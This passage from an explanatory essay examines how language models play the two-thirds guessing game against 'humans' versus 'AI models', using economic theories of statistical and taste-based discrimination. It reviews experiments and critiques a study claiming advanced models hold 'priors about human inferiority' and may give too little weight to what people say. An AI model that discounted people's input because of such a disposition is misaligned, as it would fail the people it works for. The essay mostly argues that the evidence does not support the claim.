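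When beliefs respond to evidence, a wrong starting point matters less and less. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for the labour market in *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination*. In their model, better information about individual workers reduces the effect of employers' misperceptions of their group, which raises the average pay of a group that employers had underrated.

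The last source is a label effect, in which the label changes the player's choice without changing its beliefs about its opponents. A player might expect the same average from humans and machines, and still guess 30 against humans and 24 against machines. For example, it may have learned to associate the word "human" with certain numbers, and repeat one of them without considering what its opponents will do. If a player's choice changes with the label in a game with a dominant strategy, that is a sign of this effect.

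A label effect can be justified, because the label is evidence of how an opponent will play. If humans and machines play differently, a player who knows nothing else about its opponents should expect different play from each group.

All four sources apply to a player that responds correctly to its beliefs. A player that responds incorrectly can show an excess gap without any of them. For example, a player might correctly expect averages of 36.7 from the humans and 15.3 from the machines in the table, but name these numbers instead of calculating the target. Its observed gap is 21.4, which is 7.4 more than warranted, although its beliefs are accurate and it treats both labels alike.

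### Three kinds of discrimination

Economists who study discrimination have long faced a similar problem. They define discrimination as treating otherwise identical people from different groups differently, and they usually distinguish two causes. In taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker described in 1957, an employer dislikes dealing with a group and is willing to lose money to avoid it. In statistical discrimination, which Edmund Phelps described in 1972, an employer can't observe how productive an applicant will be and uses the group's average to help estimate it.

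The second explanation usually assumes that the employer is right about the average. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, drop this assumption and so distinguish three cases. Accurate statistical discrimination corresponds to a warranted gap, inaccurate statistical discrimination to an excess gap caused by wrong beliefs, and taste-based discrimination to a label effect not caused by beliefs.

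A numerical example from their paper shows how easily wrong beliefs can be mistaken for taste. Applicants from group M have an average productivity of 5, and those from group F have an average of 4.5. The employer sees a test score for each applicant and estimates productivity by giving the score a weight of 0.8 and the group average a weight of 0.2. If the employer requires an estimate of at least 6, applicants from group M need a score of at least 6.25. With accurate beliefs, the employer would require 6.375 from group F. Suppose researchers find that the employer actually requires 6.75 from group F. The observed gap is then 0.5, the warranted gap is 0.125 and the excess gap is 0.375.

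At least three different employers would behave in this way:

- One knows that group F averages 4.5 but wants an estimate of 6.3 from its members instead of 6, which is a matter of taste.
- Another wants 6 from everybody but wrongly believes that group F averages only 3.
- A third believes that the groups are equally productive and wants 6.4 from group F, so its taste is stronger and its belief is too generous.

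The three employers make identical hiring decisions for every score. A researcher who assumes that employers know the true averages will conclude that all three have the first employer's taste. That conclusion is badly wrong for the second employer, who has no such taste. Bohren and colleagues prove that comparing decisions with real outcomes can sometimes rule out accurate statistical discrimination, but cannot separate taste from wrong beliefs.

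Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 papers that tested for discrimination, published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Of these, 49 tested whether the discrimination came from taste or beliefs, but only 7 tested whether the beliefs were accurate.

They also ran an experiment in which this distinction reversed the conclusion. They had 589 people in the United States and India answer 50 mathematics questions, and asked 577 others to act as employers. Each employer saw 20 profiles listing nationality, gender, age and details such as favourite sport, and named the highest wage they would pay each person. An employer who hired someone earned one cent for every correct answer, minus the wage.

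Employers believed that Americans would answer 2.72 fewer questions correctly than Indians, and offered them 2.14 cents less on average. In fact, the Americans had answered 0.65 more questions correctly, although this difference was not statistically significant. The mistaken belief more than explains the wage gap, and the remaining 0.58 points suggest, if anything, a slight preference for Americans. Comparing wages only with performance, as is usual, would instead suggest a preference for Indians. After the employers saw the true averages, the wage gap shrank by half.

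### Where the parallel fails

Language models may have nothing that corresponds to an employer's taste. Economists attribute any difference in treatment that beliefs don't explain to preference. In a model's play, this unexplained part may also include arithmetic mistakes and memorised answers, so it would be wrong to call it prejudice without further evidence. It is hard to interpret even when people make the decisions. Employers in the experiment offered women 1.05 cents less than men, while the women had answered 3.32 fewer questions correctly. Bohren and colleagues point out that people may narrow such a gap because they think equal pay is fair, but the usual comparison would count this as a taste against men.

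A second difference is that the behaviour a player predicts can depend on who that player is. In the hiring example, an applicant's productivity is fixed before the employer decides. In a game, people choose their actions partly by thinking about who they are playing, as the students who faced ChatGPT and Claude did. Some theories of discrimination share this feature. Kenneth Arrow described in 1973 how a productivity difference between groups can be part of a self-fulfilling equilibrium.

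Showing that a belief about a group is accurate also does less to rule out bias in hiring than in the guessing game. A player needs to know the crowd's average, and using it wrongs nobody, but an employer judges one person at a time and may reject a capable applicant because of a true fact about other people.

### Accurate on average, wrong about this person

In the hiring example, suppose one applicant from each group scores 6.25. An employer with accurate beliefs and no taste for discrimination estimates the group M applicant's productivity at 6.0 and the group F applicant's at 5.9, and hires only the first. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes a definition under which this counts as statistical discrimination against an individual, because two people with the same score receive different estimates due to their groups. More evidence reduces the difference.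 If each applicant takes four such tests and averages 6.25, the estimates are 6.18 and 6.15, and the employer hires both.

The same problem arises when a model plays against a single person. Suppose it predicts that the opponent will reason like the average student, but the opponent is a game theorist. If the model had no evidence of this, its prediction was calibrated and the error was bad luck. But if the opponent had already explained the equilibrium, or had played it for ten rounds, the right reference population was people who do those things. A model that still predicts average play has not updated on that evidence.

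A model that sees the same short record for a human and a machine may have good reason to expect slightly different play from them, but its expectations should converge as the records get longer. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) notes that US law permits some statistical discrimination if the decision maker can prove that decisions based only on other information would be statistically worse. A similar test for a model would be whether the label "human" still improves its predictions once it has seen how the opponent plays.

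### Right by luck

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, typically guessed 22 in Kim's tests, whether it faced humans, other AIs or AIs like itself. Against Nagel's students, that guess would have been only two points below the target number. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, typically guessed 0 against all three, which is the right answer if everyone else guesses 0 too. Each model gave the same answer whoever its opponents were, so neither result is evidence that the model knew anything about them.

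Two mistakes can also cancel out. A player who expects Nagel's students to average 24, which is far too low, and then also guesses 24 will get as close to the target as a player who understands both the students and the game.

In a single game these players win as often as a calibrated player would, so the difference shows only when conditions change. Against Nagel's students in the p = 1/2 game, the target number was about 13. A player with accurate beliefs who responds to them correctly would have chosen about 13, while one who always answers 22 would have missed by about nine points.

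## Ability to reason versus belief about the opponent

In a large guessing game, two players may both guess 33 for different reasons. One takes a single step of reasoning from an average of 50 and never thinks of taking another. The other could follow the argument all the way to 0 but expects the rest of the group to guess at random. We can't distinguish them by their guesses, however many times they play against the same group. If game theorists replace their opponents, the second player will guess lower, while the first will probably guess 33 again.

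A language model that guesses 20 against humans presents the same difficulty. It may be unable to reason any further, or it may predict that people will reason no further. The guess is evidence of the model's beliefs about people only in the second case. Economists call this an identification problem, because two causes produce the same data. They have tackled it by changing the opponents, fixing what the opponents do, or removing them from the game.

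### Graduate students and random computers

Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012), in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, had 329 undergraduates play the two-thirds game in groups of eight for a prize of $10. The students wrote down their numbers at the start of a lecture and learned the result at the end. They faced four kinds of opponents:

- 91 students played against one another.
- 99 students each played against seven economics graduate students with training in such games, who had played among themselves a few days earlier.
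- 85 students each played against seven computers and knew that every computer would pick a number from 0 to 100 at random.
- 54 students made eight choices each, one for every possible mix of graduates and computers, from seven computers to seven graduates.

The random computers are useful because a student who knows how they choose has no reason to wonder how well they reason or what they expect of others. The computers' expected average is 50, so the target number in a group of eight is 31.8. A student should choose about 32 whether they can take one step of reasoning or ten. A student who chooses a very different number has failed to work out the best response, since an unusual opinion of the opponents can't explain the choice. The test therefore shows whether someone can take one step, but not how many more they could take.

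| Opponents | Mean guess | Median guess | At level 1 | At level 2 or beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other undergraduates | 35.1 | 33 | 25% | 26% |
| Graduate students | 28.6 | 27 | 20% | 35% |
| Random computers | 34.3 | 33 | 49% | – |

Against the computers, 49 percent of students chose a number between 30 and 37, most often 33, which is the answer if you forget that your own number counts towards the average. In the other two groups, 51 and 55 percent of students were at level 1 or beyond. About half of the students could take at least one step of reasoning, whoever they were playing, but how far they went depended on their opponents. Against graduates, one student in ten guessed below 1, but nobody did against other undergraduates. Some students who looked like level-1 players against the computers could evidently have gone further.

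Twice as many students chose level-1 numbers against the computers as against other undergraduates, but the mean guesses differ by less than a point. Comparing only the means would suggest that the students treated both kinds of opponents alike. Researchers who report only a language model's typical guess can miss a similar difference.

Among the 54 students who made eight choices, the mean guess fell from 38.6 to 30.8 as graduates replaced computers among their opponents, but few students matched that average pattern. Twenty-three lowered their guesses steadily, from an average of 34.3 against seven computers to 16.2 against seven graduates. Another 24 moved up and down with no pattern and averaged about 45 against both kinds of opponent. Five gave the same number every time. The guess therefore depended on beliefs about the opponents for a little under half of the students, but not for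 most of the others.

The 23 students who adjusted moved in the right direction, but they were not necessarily calibrated. A guess of 16.2 hits the target if the seven graduates average about 25, and Agranov and colleagues note that the students were mistaken about how the graduates had played.

The estimate that half of the students can take a step also depends on the conditions of the exercise, which took less than ten minutes. A student who could have found the answer with more time or for more money counts as unable to find it.

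### When another step of thinking is worth the effort

Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, built a model in which people think harder when more is at stake. Every further step of reasoning has a cost c(k), which depends on the person's ability, and a value v(k), which depends on the payoffs of the game. The person continues as long as the next step is worth its cost:

stop at the first k for which c(k + 1) > v(k + 1)

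The cognitive bound is the level at which the person stops reasoning. People in this model look only one step ahead, because they can't know what they have not yet thought of, so they may stop before a hard step even if all the later ones are easy.

The opponent plays no part in setting this bound. Beliefs about the opponent matter only afterwards, when the player decides how much of their understanding to use. In the simplest version of the model,

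level played = the smaller of (own bound) and (level expected of the opponent + 1)

Suppose that each step of reasoning is worth 5 units of effort to a player, and that the first four steps take 1, 3, 4 and 7 units. The player stops after three steps because the fourth takes more effort than it is worth. If they expect the opponent to play at level 1, they play at level 2 and leave their third step unused. If they think the opponent is a much better reasoner, they play at level 3, the highest level they can reach. A player's moves therefore reveal their reasoning ability when they consider the opponent strong, but their beliefs about the opponent when they consider the opponent weak.

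If the value of a step rises to 8, the fourth step becomes worthwhile, and the player will play at a higher level against the strong opponent. Against the weak one, they will still play at level 2, unless they think the higher stakes make that opponent think harder too.

Alaoui and Penta tested the model on 120 students in Barcelona with a version of Arad and Rubinstein's money-request game. Players request between 11 and 20 tokens, and each further step of reasoning means requesting one less in the hope of a bonus. In this version players also get 10 extra tokens for a tie, so a player who expects the opponent to request 11 should also request 11. In the original game the best response to 11 is 20, so a request for 19 could come from a player at level 1 or at level 11.

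The researchers divided the students into two groups, either by subject (mathematics and sciences or humanities) or by their score on a reasoning test, and told them which group their opponent came from. The science students and high scorers asked for more, and so used fewer steps of reasoning, against the other group than against their own. The humanities students and low scorers asked for less against the other group. Both groups therefore treated the science students and high scorers as the deeper thinkers. When the bonus rose from 20 tokens (€1) to 80 (€4), both groups asked for less, as the model predicts.

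These results show that beliefs and stakes matter, but they don't show whether a particular student had reached the limit of their ability. In *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2017), the same researchers tested this by explaining to 80 of the students how the chain of best responses leads to 11, then having them play against people who had not had the lesson. A student who already understood the game and was only responding to a low opinion of the opponent should make the same request after the lesson, while a student who had been at their limit should make a lower one.

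The humanities students and low scorers lowered their requests by 1.9 tokens on average against the supposedly stronger group and by 0.85 against their own. The science students and high scorers lowered theirs by 0.7 against their own group, but showed no significant change against the weaker one. Sixty other students, who knew nothing about their opponents' abilities, also showed no significant change. So when people have no particular information about an opponent, their play seems to depend mostly on what they believe about that opponent, and the limits of their own reasoning show when they think the opponent is strong.

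Teaching people the solution may also change what they expect of others, which is a weakness of the method. The *Spektrum* readers who had solved the guessing game overestimated how many other readers had solved it. If the students in Barcelona made the same mistake after their lesson, part of the fall in their requests came from their beliefs about others rather than from better understanding.

### A guessing game for one player

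Another way to separate ability from belief is to remove the opponent. In *A diagnosis on the relationship between equilibrium play, stated beliefs, and best responses* (Bosch-Rosa and Meissner, 2017), 80 people in Berlin played a guessing game against themselves. Each chose two numbers from 0 to 100, and the target was two thirds of the average of the two. For each number they received €1, minus 5 cents for every point it was from the target. Someone who chose 33 twice had a target of 22 and earned 90 cents, while someone who chose 0 twice earned the full €2.

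This is an arithmetic problem that doesn't require predicting anyone else's behaviour. Only 25 of the 80 solved it, or 30 if we include everyone who chose two numbers below 2. This supports Grosskopf and Nagel's conclusion that guesses above 0 come mainly from people's own limited reasoning.

The same people then played a two-player version in which payment again depended on distance from the target. Under this rule the best response is half of the opponent's number, so 0 is no longer a dominant strategy. Of the 25 who had solved the first task, 24 now chose 0. Bosch-Rosa and Meissner calculated that a number near 9 would have earned the most against the average guess of the other participants. By that measure, the solvers understood the game but misjudged how others would play it.

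But each person in the experiment faced one randomly chosen opponent, not an average. When payment falls evenly with distance, the best choice is half of the median guess, which was 2, so the best number was about 1. Because 40 percent of the participants chose 0, the solvers lost at most a cent or two by choosing 0 too. The experiment is good evidence that many people can't solve the game even alone, but it does not show that those who can solve it misjudge others.

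It also shows that ability and belief are hard to separate completely. Participants who had done better in the one-player game predicted the others' choices more accurately, and their own choices were closer to the best response to those predictions. A player who doesn't understand a game has little basis for predicting how others will play it, so a wrong belief about opponents may result from limited ability.

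### Games that give each depth its own move

To measure how deeply a language model reasons, researchers need a game in which different depths lead to different moves. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, turn this into a formal condition. If a(k) is the move of a level-k player, a game is distinguishable up to depth K when

a(j) ≠ a(k) for any two different levels j and k from 0 to K

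Some games in earlier tests of language models fail this condition. Suppose two players each claim some of ten items and get nothing if their claims add up to more than ten. If a level-0 player claims six, a level-1 player claims the remaining four, and a level-2 player claims six again, so a claim of six could come from either a level-0 or a level-2 player. The guessing game separates the levels better, but the guesses at high levels are all close to 0. If players must choose whole numbers, level-9 and level-10 players both choose 1.

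Zhang and Sarkar designed a game, Ring 11–20, for five players arranged in a circle. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 20 and earns that number. A player earns 10 more if their number is exactly 3 below the left neighbour's, and 3 more if it is exactly 7 above the right neighbour's.

A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and picks 20. A level-1 player expects 20 from both neighbours, so they pick 17 and earn 27. The next two levels subtract 3 again, which gives 14 and 11. A level-4 player expects 11 from both neighbours. Another subtraction would give 8, which earns only 18 with the bonus, and picking 20 would earn 20. But 18 is exactly 7 above 11 and earns 21, so the level-4 player picks 18. The moves for levels 0 to 9 are

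20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13

At level 10 the sequence returns to 20, so the game can't distinguish level 10 from level 0.

If the sequence had no jumps, a model could give the right answer without reasoning about the other players. A model that only keeps subtracting 3 will answer 8 at level 4, which is not the correct move at any level in the sequence. The three other games in the study lack this safeguard because their correct moves rise or fall by a constant amount at almost every level. The first is a version of the money-request game with numbers from 50 to 70, changed so that a memorised answer would be wrong. The second is an all-pay auction, in which both bidders pay their bids but only the higher bidder wins the prize. The third is the Nash demand game, in which two players claim shares of 20.

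### Told the opponent's level, or left to infer it

Zhang and Sarkar tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B on all four games, at depths from 1 to 10. In one condition, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasons. In the other, the model could only look up 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table gives the percentage of correct moves. The last column covers the condition with the least noise in the past moves.

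| Game | Level described, three other models | Level described, Sonnet 4.6 | Level inferred, all four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money request, 50–70 | 88.5–91 | 49 | 80.5–90.5 |
| Ring 11–20 | 71–87 | 41 | 55–66 |
| All-pay auction | 87.5–92.5 | 54 | 10–18 |
| Nash demand | 83.5–88 | 49 | 0.5–2.5 |

When the prompts specified the opponent's level, three of the models were right in most trials, even in the ring game, where continuing a simple pattern gives the wrong answer. So these models can follow a long chain of best responses in a game they are unlikely to have seen. Sonnet 4.6 scored much lower, but at least 91 percent of its moves in each game were within one level of the correct one. It calculated the individual best responses correctly but, at greater depths, usually stopped one step early. Its errors began at the depth where the prompts switched from describing the opponent's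 reasoning in words to naming the opponent's level, so the change in wording may have caused them.

When the models had to infer the opponent's level from past moves, accuracy stayed high in the money-request game, fell for most models in the ring game, and collapsed in the auction and the demand game. But Sonnet 4.6 did better when it inferred the level from past moves than when it was given a description, both in the money-request game (81 percent versus 49 percent) and in the ring game (61 percent versus 41 percent). Zhang and Sarkar conclude that inferring the opponent's level from past play is much harder for the models than reasoning from a stated level.

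However, the scoring explains much of the collapse. The opponents in this condition make quantal responses, so they often don't play the move that belongs to their level. Zhang and Sarkar count an answer as correct only if it is the best response to the opponent's most likely move. A good player also considers the less likely moves, and in every game this changes the answer at some depths.

In an auction where the prize is 12 and a tie pays 6, an opponent at level 5 bids 5 about 63 percent of the time, 6 about 23 percent, and more than 6 most of the rest, according to the study's formula. A bid of 6 is scored as correct and earns 3.0 on average, but a bid of 7 earns 3.9. At eight of the ten depths, the most profitable bid is one above the "correct" one. A player who always made the most profitable bid would score 10 percent and be within one level of the "correct" bid 90 percent of the time.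 The four models scored 10 to 18 percent and were within one level 77.5 to 89.5 percent of the time.

The effect is larger in the demand game. If the two claims add up to more than 20, the player with the lower claim gets 80 percent of it and the other gets nothing. A level-1 opponent claims 19 about 41 percent of the time and otherwise usually claims a little less. The "correct" reply of 18 beats only a claim of 19 or 20 and earns about 5.9 on average, while a claim of 15 earns about 10.5. In the ring game, the most profitable move differs from the "correct" one at five of the nine depths that Zhang and Sarkar scored. For example, a level-2 neighbour plays 14 about 67 percent of the time, so the "correct" reply of 11 earns about 17.7 on average, while 20 always earns at least 20. A player who always made the most profitable move would score only 44 percent, and all four models scored higher.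 In the money-request game, the bonus is so large that opponents above level 0 mostly keep to the move for their level. The most profitable move differs from the "correct" one only at the first and last of the ten depths, and accuracy stayed high.

The low scores are therefore poor evidence that the models misread their opponents. In the least noisy condition, what the models wrote about the opponent's next move also matched the opponent's true level at most depths. The models seem able to reason to a considerable depth and to adjust to an opponent's record, at least when the opponent is an artificial player with a fixed level.

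### What different guesses against humans and AIs reveal

A model that guesses 0 against AIs and 20 against people, like many of those Kim tested, can produce a deeper answer than 20, since the rules are the same in both cases. Its higher guess against people must come from what it expects of them or from a label effect. The gap between the two guesses doesn't show whether that expectation is accurate.

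The model may still have taken the 0 from memory, because 0 is the published solution to a famous game. Recalling that solution is easier than working out the best response to people who stop reasoning partway. The 20 could also come from memory, since it is close to the numbers that have won against real people. A simple check is to have the model play against random computers, as in Agranov and colleagues' experiment. If it also answers about 32 against seven opponents who pick at random, it has at least matched its guess to the opponents described, although that answer could come from memory too, since 33 is a well-known number in this game.

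If a model always guesses the same number, the guess doesn't establish that the model can reason strategically or what it believes about its opponents. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5 guessed 44.44 at every setting of the parameter that controls randomness. Teo argues that models of this kind retrieve a fixed level instead of computing one, so the guess may not come from strategic reasoning, even though 44.44 is the highest guess left after two rounds of elimination. Teo also did not vary the opponents, so the guess doesn't show what the model expected of them. GPT-4.1 Nano's constant guess of 0 is similarly ambiguous, because the model may have worked out the equilibrium or recalled the textbook answer.

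A model may also make the same guess against humans and AIs while holding different opinions of them. Suppose two models both consider AIs far better reasoners than people, and both expect people to average 33. One can follow the argument to its end, so it guesses 22 against people and 0 against AIs. The other can't get past the second step, so it guesses 22 against both. Only the stronger reasoner shows a gap, even though both have the same opinion of people. If newer models show a larger gap than older ones, the reason may therefore be better reasoning rather than a lower opinion of people.

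## The claim that models look down on human reasoning

Newer models show a larger gap than older ones, and Kim interprets this as a sign that advanced models have a low opinion of people. The paper reports every model's guesses in enough detail to compare them with how people and the models themselves play.

### Three prompts and 28 models

In October 2025, Kim had 13 models from OpenAI, 10 from Anthropic and 5 from Google play the two-thirds game. They ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered three prompts that were identical except for the opponents, who were "humans", "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Each model answered each prompt in 50 separate runs, for a total of 4,200 guesses. Models with a reasoning mode used it at the highest setting. The prompts asked for the reasoning before the number so that models would not pick a number and justify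 it afterwards.

Kim summarises each model by its median guess, because many models answer 0 in some runs and a much higher number in others, and a mean describes neither. Kim sorts the models into three groups. The table shows the average of the models' mean guesses in each group.

| Group | Models | Against humans | Against other AIs | Against AIs "like you" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick convergence to equilibrium | 12 | 19.3 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
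| Graded differences | 9 | 18.6 | 9.3 | 6.9 |
| No difference, or an odd pattern | 7 | 22.9 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

The first group typically guessed 0 against both kinds of AI. It includes the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models, OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, and Claude Haiku 4.5. The second group guessed lower against AIs than against people, but usually not 0. It consists of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and six Claude models. The third group contains older and smaller models.

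Kim calls the 21 models in the first two groups "self-aware" because they adjust their play when their opponents resemble them. Kim uses the term only for this behaviour and does not claim that the models are conscious. The economist Tyler Cowen, who posted the abstract on the blog *Marginal Revolution* in November 2025, disagreed with the term but found the results interesting. The median of these 21 models' typical guesses was 20 against humans and 0 against both other AIs and AIs like themselves.

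### From a lower guess to human inferiority

Kim's argument has five steps:

1. Most advanced models guess lower against AIs than against humans.
2. A lower guess means that the model expects its opponents to be more rational.
3. These models therefore believe that AIs are more rational than people.
4. They guess lowest against AIs like themselves, so they rank themselves above other AIs.
5. They have "strong priors about human inferiority", which may lead them to give too little weight to what people say.

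The difference in guesses is real, and it is large in most of the models. But some of the figures that make it look universal follow from how Kim chose the 21 models counted as self-aware. Each had to guess significantly lower against AIs than against humans, and no higher against AIs like itself than against other AIs, so all 21 rank humans last. Gemini 2.0 Flash and its smaller version, Flash-Lite, also guessed significantly lower against AIs than against humans, but Kim put them in the third group because their guesses went up again when the prompt said "like you".

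This selection matters most for the claim that models rank themselves first. Among the 21 models, the typical guess fell by an average of 1.15 points from "other AI models" to "AI models like you", compared with 0.45 points across all 28.

If the guesses are best responses, the models do expect AIs to guess lower than people, and that belief is true, at least of these AIs. When the prompt named other AIs as the opponents, the 28 models guessed 8.6 on average, while even the readers of the *Financial Times* averaged 18.9. (The AIs' low average depends on what they knew about their opponents. The same 28 models averaged 20.0 when the prompt named humans.)

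The weakest step in the argument is from models treating people differently to models considering them inferior. A player who correctly expects people to reason less far than AIs is not biased. Kim never compares the models' guesses with the best guess against people, although the paper contains the numbers for a rough comparison. It summarises experiments in which people most often guess between about 22 and 33. A player who believed this summary should guess two thirds of that, or between about 15 and 22. The typical guesses of 20 of the 21 models are in that range. The exception is GPT-4.1 Mini, whose typical guess of 12.5 is too low, so if anything it overestimated how far people reason.

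The gap is also a poor measure of what a model expects of people. The two groups guessed almost the same number against humans, 19.3 and 18.6, but the first group's typical guess averaged 20 points lower against other AIs than against humans, and the second group's averaged 10 points lower. Nearly all of this difference comes from what the groups expect of AIs, so the first group's larger gap does not show that it thinks much less of people.

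Kim's measure also misses a model's low expectations of people when the model expects just as little of other opponents. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, typically guessed 33 against all three kinds of opponent. If that was a best response, it expected people to guess at random, which is a lower opinion of them than any of the 21 models showed. But because it had no gap, the measure doesn't count it as looking down on people.

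### How large a gap real play warrants

Kim's prompts don't state the number of players, so the warranted gap between a model's guesses against people and its guesses against AIs is easiest to estimate for a large group. In a large group, the best guess against either kind of opponent is about two thirds of the opponents' average guess.

The AIs' average depends on which models are playing. All 28 averaged 8.6, so the best guess against them is about 5.8. The 21 averaged 4.9, so the best guess against them is about 3.3. The best guess against Nagel's students in Bonn is 24.5. The warranted gap is therefore 24.5 − 5.8 = 18.7 if the AI opponents are all 28 models, and 24.5 − 3.3 = 21.2 if they are the 21. Kim reports a gap of 20.

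| Human opponents | Best guess against them | Warranted gap, all 28 AIs | Warranted gap, the 21 AIs | A guess of 20 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonn students | 24.5 | 18.7 | 21.2 | 4.5 too low |
| First-year students, 18 players | 19.5 | 13.8 | 16.3 | 0.5 too high |
| Readers of *Expansión* | 17.0 | 11.2 | 13.7 | 3.0 too high |
| Readers of *Spektrum* | 14.7 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 5.3 too high |
| Readers of the *Financial Times* | 12.6 | 6.9 | 9.4 | 7.4 too high |

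If the Bonn students are the right comparison, the models overestimated human reasoning. Their guesses of 20 against humans and 0 against AIs were both too low. The gap between the guesses is still almost exactly right, because the models overestimated both kinds of opponent by similar amounts.

The same guesses look biased when compared with the results from *Financial Times* readers. Those results justify a gap of only 7 to 9 points, so a gap of 20 is more than twice as large as it should be. Most of the excess in this case comes from underestimating the readers, since a guess of 20 implies an average of 30 and they averaged 19. But a model told only that its opponents are "humans" has little basis for predicting such a well-prepared group.

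The first-year students fall in between. A guess of 20 is almost perfect against them, but the gap of 20 between that guess and a guess of 0 against AIs is still 4 to 6 points too large. Nearly all of the excess comes from the guess of 0, because the AIs didn't average 0. A researcher who looked only at the gap could wrongly conclude that the models underrate the students.

The figure of 20 also overstates how much a typical model changes its guess. It is the difference between two medians, 20 and 0, each taken across the 21 models. When we calculate the gap for each model, the median is 16 and the mean is 15.6. A gap of 15.6 is 3 to 6 points too small for the Bonn students, about right for the first-year students, and still 6 to 9 points too large for the readers of the *Financial Times*.

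These comparisons show that the word "inferiority" needs evidence that the paper doesn't provide. For students, the best-studied players of this game, the models' guesses against humans were either close to the best guess or too low. The comparisons don't show that the models are calibrated about people in general, because each prompt described the humans in a single word.

### Too much credit for other AIs

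The clearest mistake the models make in Kim's data is in their play against other AIs. Twelve of the 21 models, and GPT-4.1 Nano from the third group, typically guessed 0, which is a best response only if the other AIs average 0.

Suppose all 28 models entered one contest and each played its typical guess against other AIs. The average would be 7.8 and the winning value 5.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which typically guessed 5, would win, and all 13 models that guessed 0 would lose. In a contest among only the 21, the winning value would be 2.7, and GPT-4, the oldest model in the group, would win with a guess of 1.

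Much of the problem comes from a few weak players. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku alone account for a third of the sum of the 28 models' average guesses. A model that expects to play only recent reasoning models has less reason to allow for such opponents. The 12 models in the first group averaged 1.6 against other AIs, so the best guess against a large group of them is about 1, and 0 is nearly right.

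The paper's wording makes it hard to say which AIs the models should have expected to play against. The prompts, as Kim prints them, refer to "other AI models", but the results section describes the opponents as "advanced AI models". If the prompts included the word "advanced", the models had some reason to expect strong opponents, and guessing 0 was a smaller mistake. The number of players also matters, because 0 is a dominant strategy against a single opponent.

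### Playing against copies

Kim bases the claim that models consider themselves the most rational players on the prompt that describes the opponents as "AI models like you". With this prompt, the typical guess was lower than against other AIs in 8 of the 21 models. In most of the others it was already 0 and could not fall, so Kim also compares the means, which were lower in 20 of the 21. For example, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.1 against other AIs and 0.9 against AIs like itself, although its typical guess was 0 in both cases.

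One reading of "like you" is exact copies that always give the same answer. If every copy guesses x, the average is x, the winning value is 2x/3, and every player misses it by x/3, so they all tie whatever x is. A model that knows its copies will answer as it does has no reason to prefer 0 to any other number, however rational it thinks they are, unless the rule for ties gives it one. Kim's prompts don't specify how the game treats ties.

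A model may instead take its copies' guesses as given and try to undercut them. If the copies do the same, the undercutting stops only at 0. A model that guesses 0 against copies may have reasoned this way. A model that guesses 20 may have failed to follow this reasoning, or may have noticed that all the copies will guess the same number anyway. The lower guess isn't clear evidence that a model has a higher opinion of itself.

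In practice, "AI models like you" probably means similar models whose answers vary from run to run. A lower guess against them can then be correct, because the phrase excludes weak opponents such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 12 models in the first group guessed 0.3 on average against AIs like themselves. The best guess against a large group of such players is about 0.2, compared with 5.8 against all 28 models. Guesses against the two groups should therefore differ by more than 5 points, but these models' mean guesses differed by only about 1. If they rank themselves above other AIs, they do so by less than their opponents' play would justify.

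The phrase may also make the opponents easier to predict. A model can be uncertain what an unnamed AI will do and more confident about a model like itself, without rating either as the better reasoner.

### When the partner is "another person"

If models generally look down on human reasoning, changing the opponent's label should affect their play in other games too. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two games by asking 16 language models to name things from 12 categories, such as a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet. In one game, a player wins by naming the same thing as a partner, and in the other by naming something different. A third version has no partner, so the answers show what players would say anyway.

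The researchers ran each model 50 times on each question and measured how often two of its answers agreed. They also asked 301 people in the United States the questions, and these people could earn a one-dollar bonus.

| Task | Two people | Two runs of the same model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No partner | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Name the same thing | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Name something different | 4% | 27% | 8% |

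In the main experiment, the prompt said the partner was another language model. In one variation it said the partner was an identical copy, and in another it said "another person". The label changed what the models wrote about their partners. Another AI model classified the reasoning and most often found that the models either described a human partner or didn't mention who the partner was.

The partner's label had little effect on how often the answers agreed. When the partner was described as a person instead of another language model, agreement rose by 0.9 percentage points in the game where the models tried to match, which was not statistically significant. It rose by 1.2 points when they tried to differ, so they did slightly but significantly worse. The label "copy" helped slightly in both games, raising agreement by 1.7 points when the models tried to match and lowering it by 2.0 points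 when they tried to differ.

Four of the 16 models are also among Kim's 21, including o4-mini, whose typical guess fell from 22 against humans to 0 against AIs. So a large gap in the guessing game doesn't seem to reflect a general tendency to play differently against people. But the small effects here are averages over all 16 models, and an individual model may have reacted more strongly.

The measure could also miss some changes in play. Ballestero and colleagues compared two runs of the same model, both with the "person" prompt. If a model switched from one favourite city to another because it expected people to prefer the second, the two runs would still agree and show no change. The experiment doesn't show how often the models would have matched a real person. People's answers are much more varied than the models', so some change in play may have been warranted. A model that doesn't change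 its play therefore isn't necessarily calibrated.

The study also suggests a reason to guess 0 against AIs that is unrelated to respect for their reasoning. Even two different models gave the same answer in 36 percent of cases when nobody asked them to match, compared with 14 percent for two people. Language models learn from similar text, which includes the famous solution to the guessing game, so a model could guess 0 because it expects other AIs to recall that solution. Researchers would have to rule this out before using the guess as evidence of a belief about rationality, as Kim does.

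### Bargaining and battlefields

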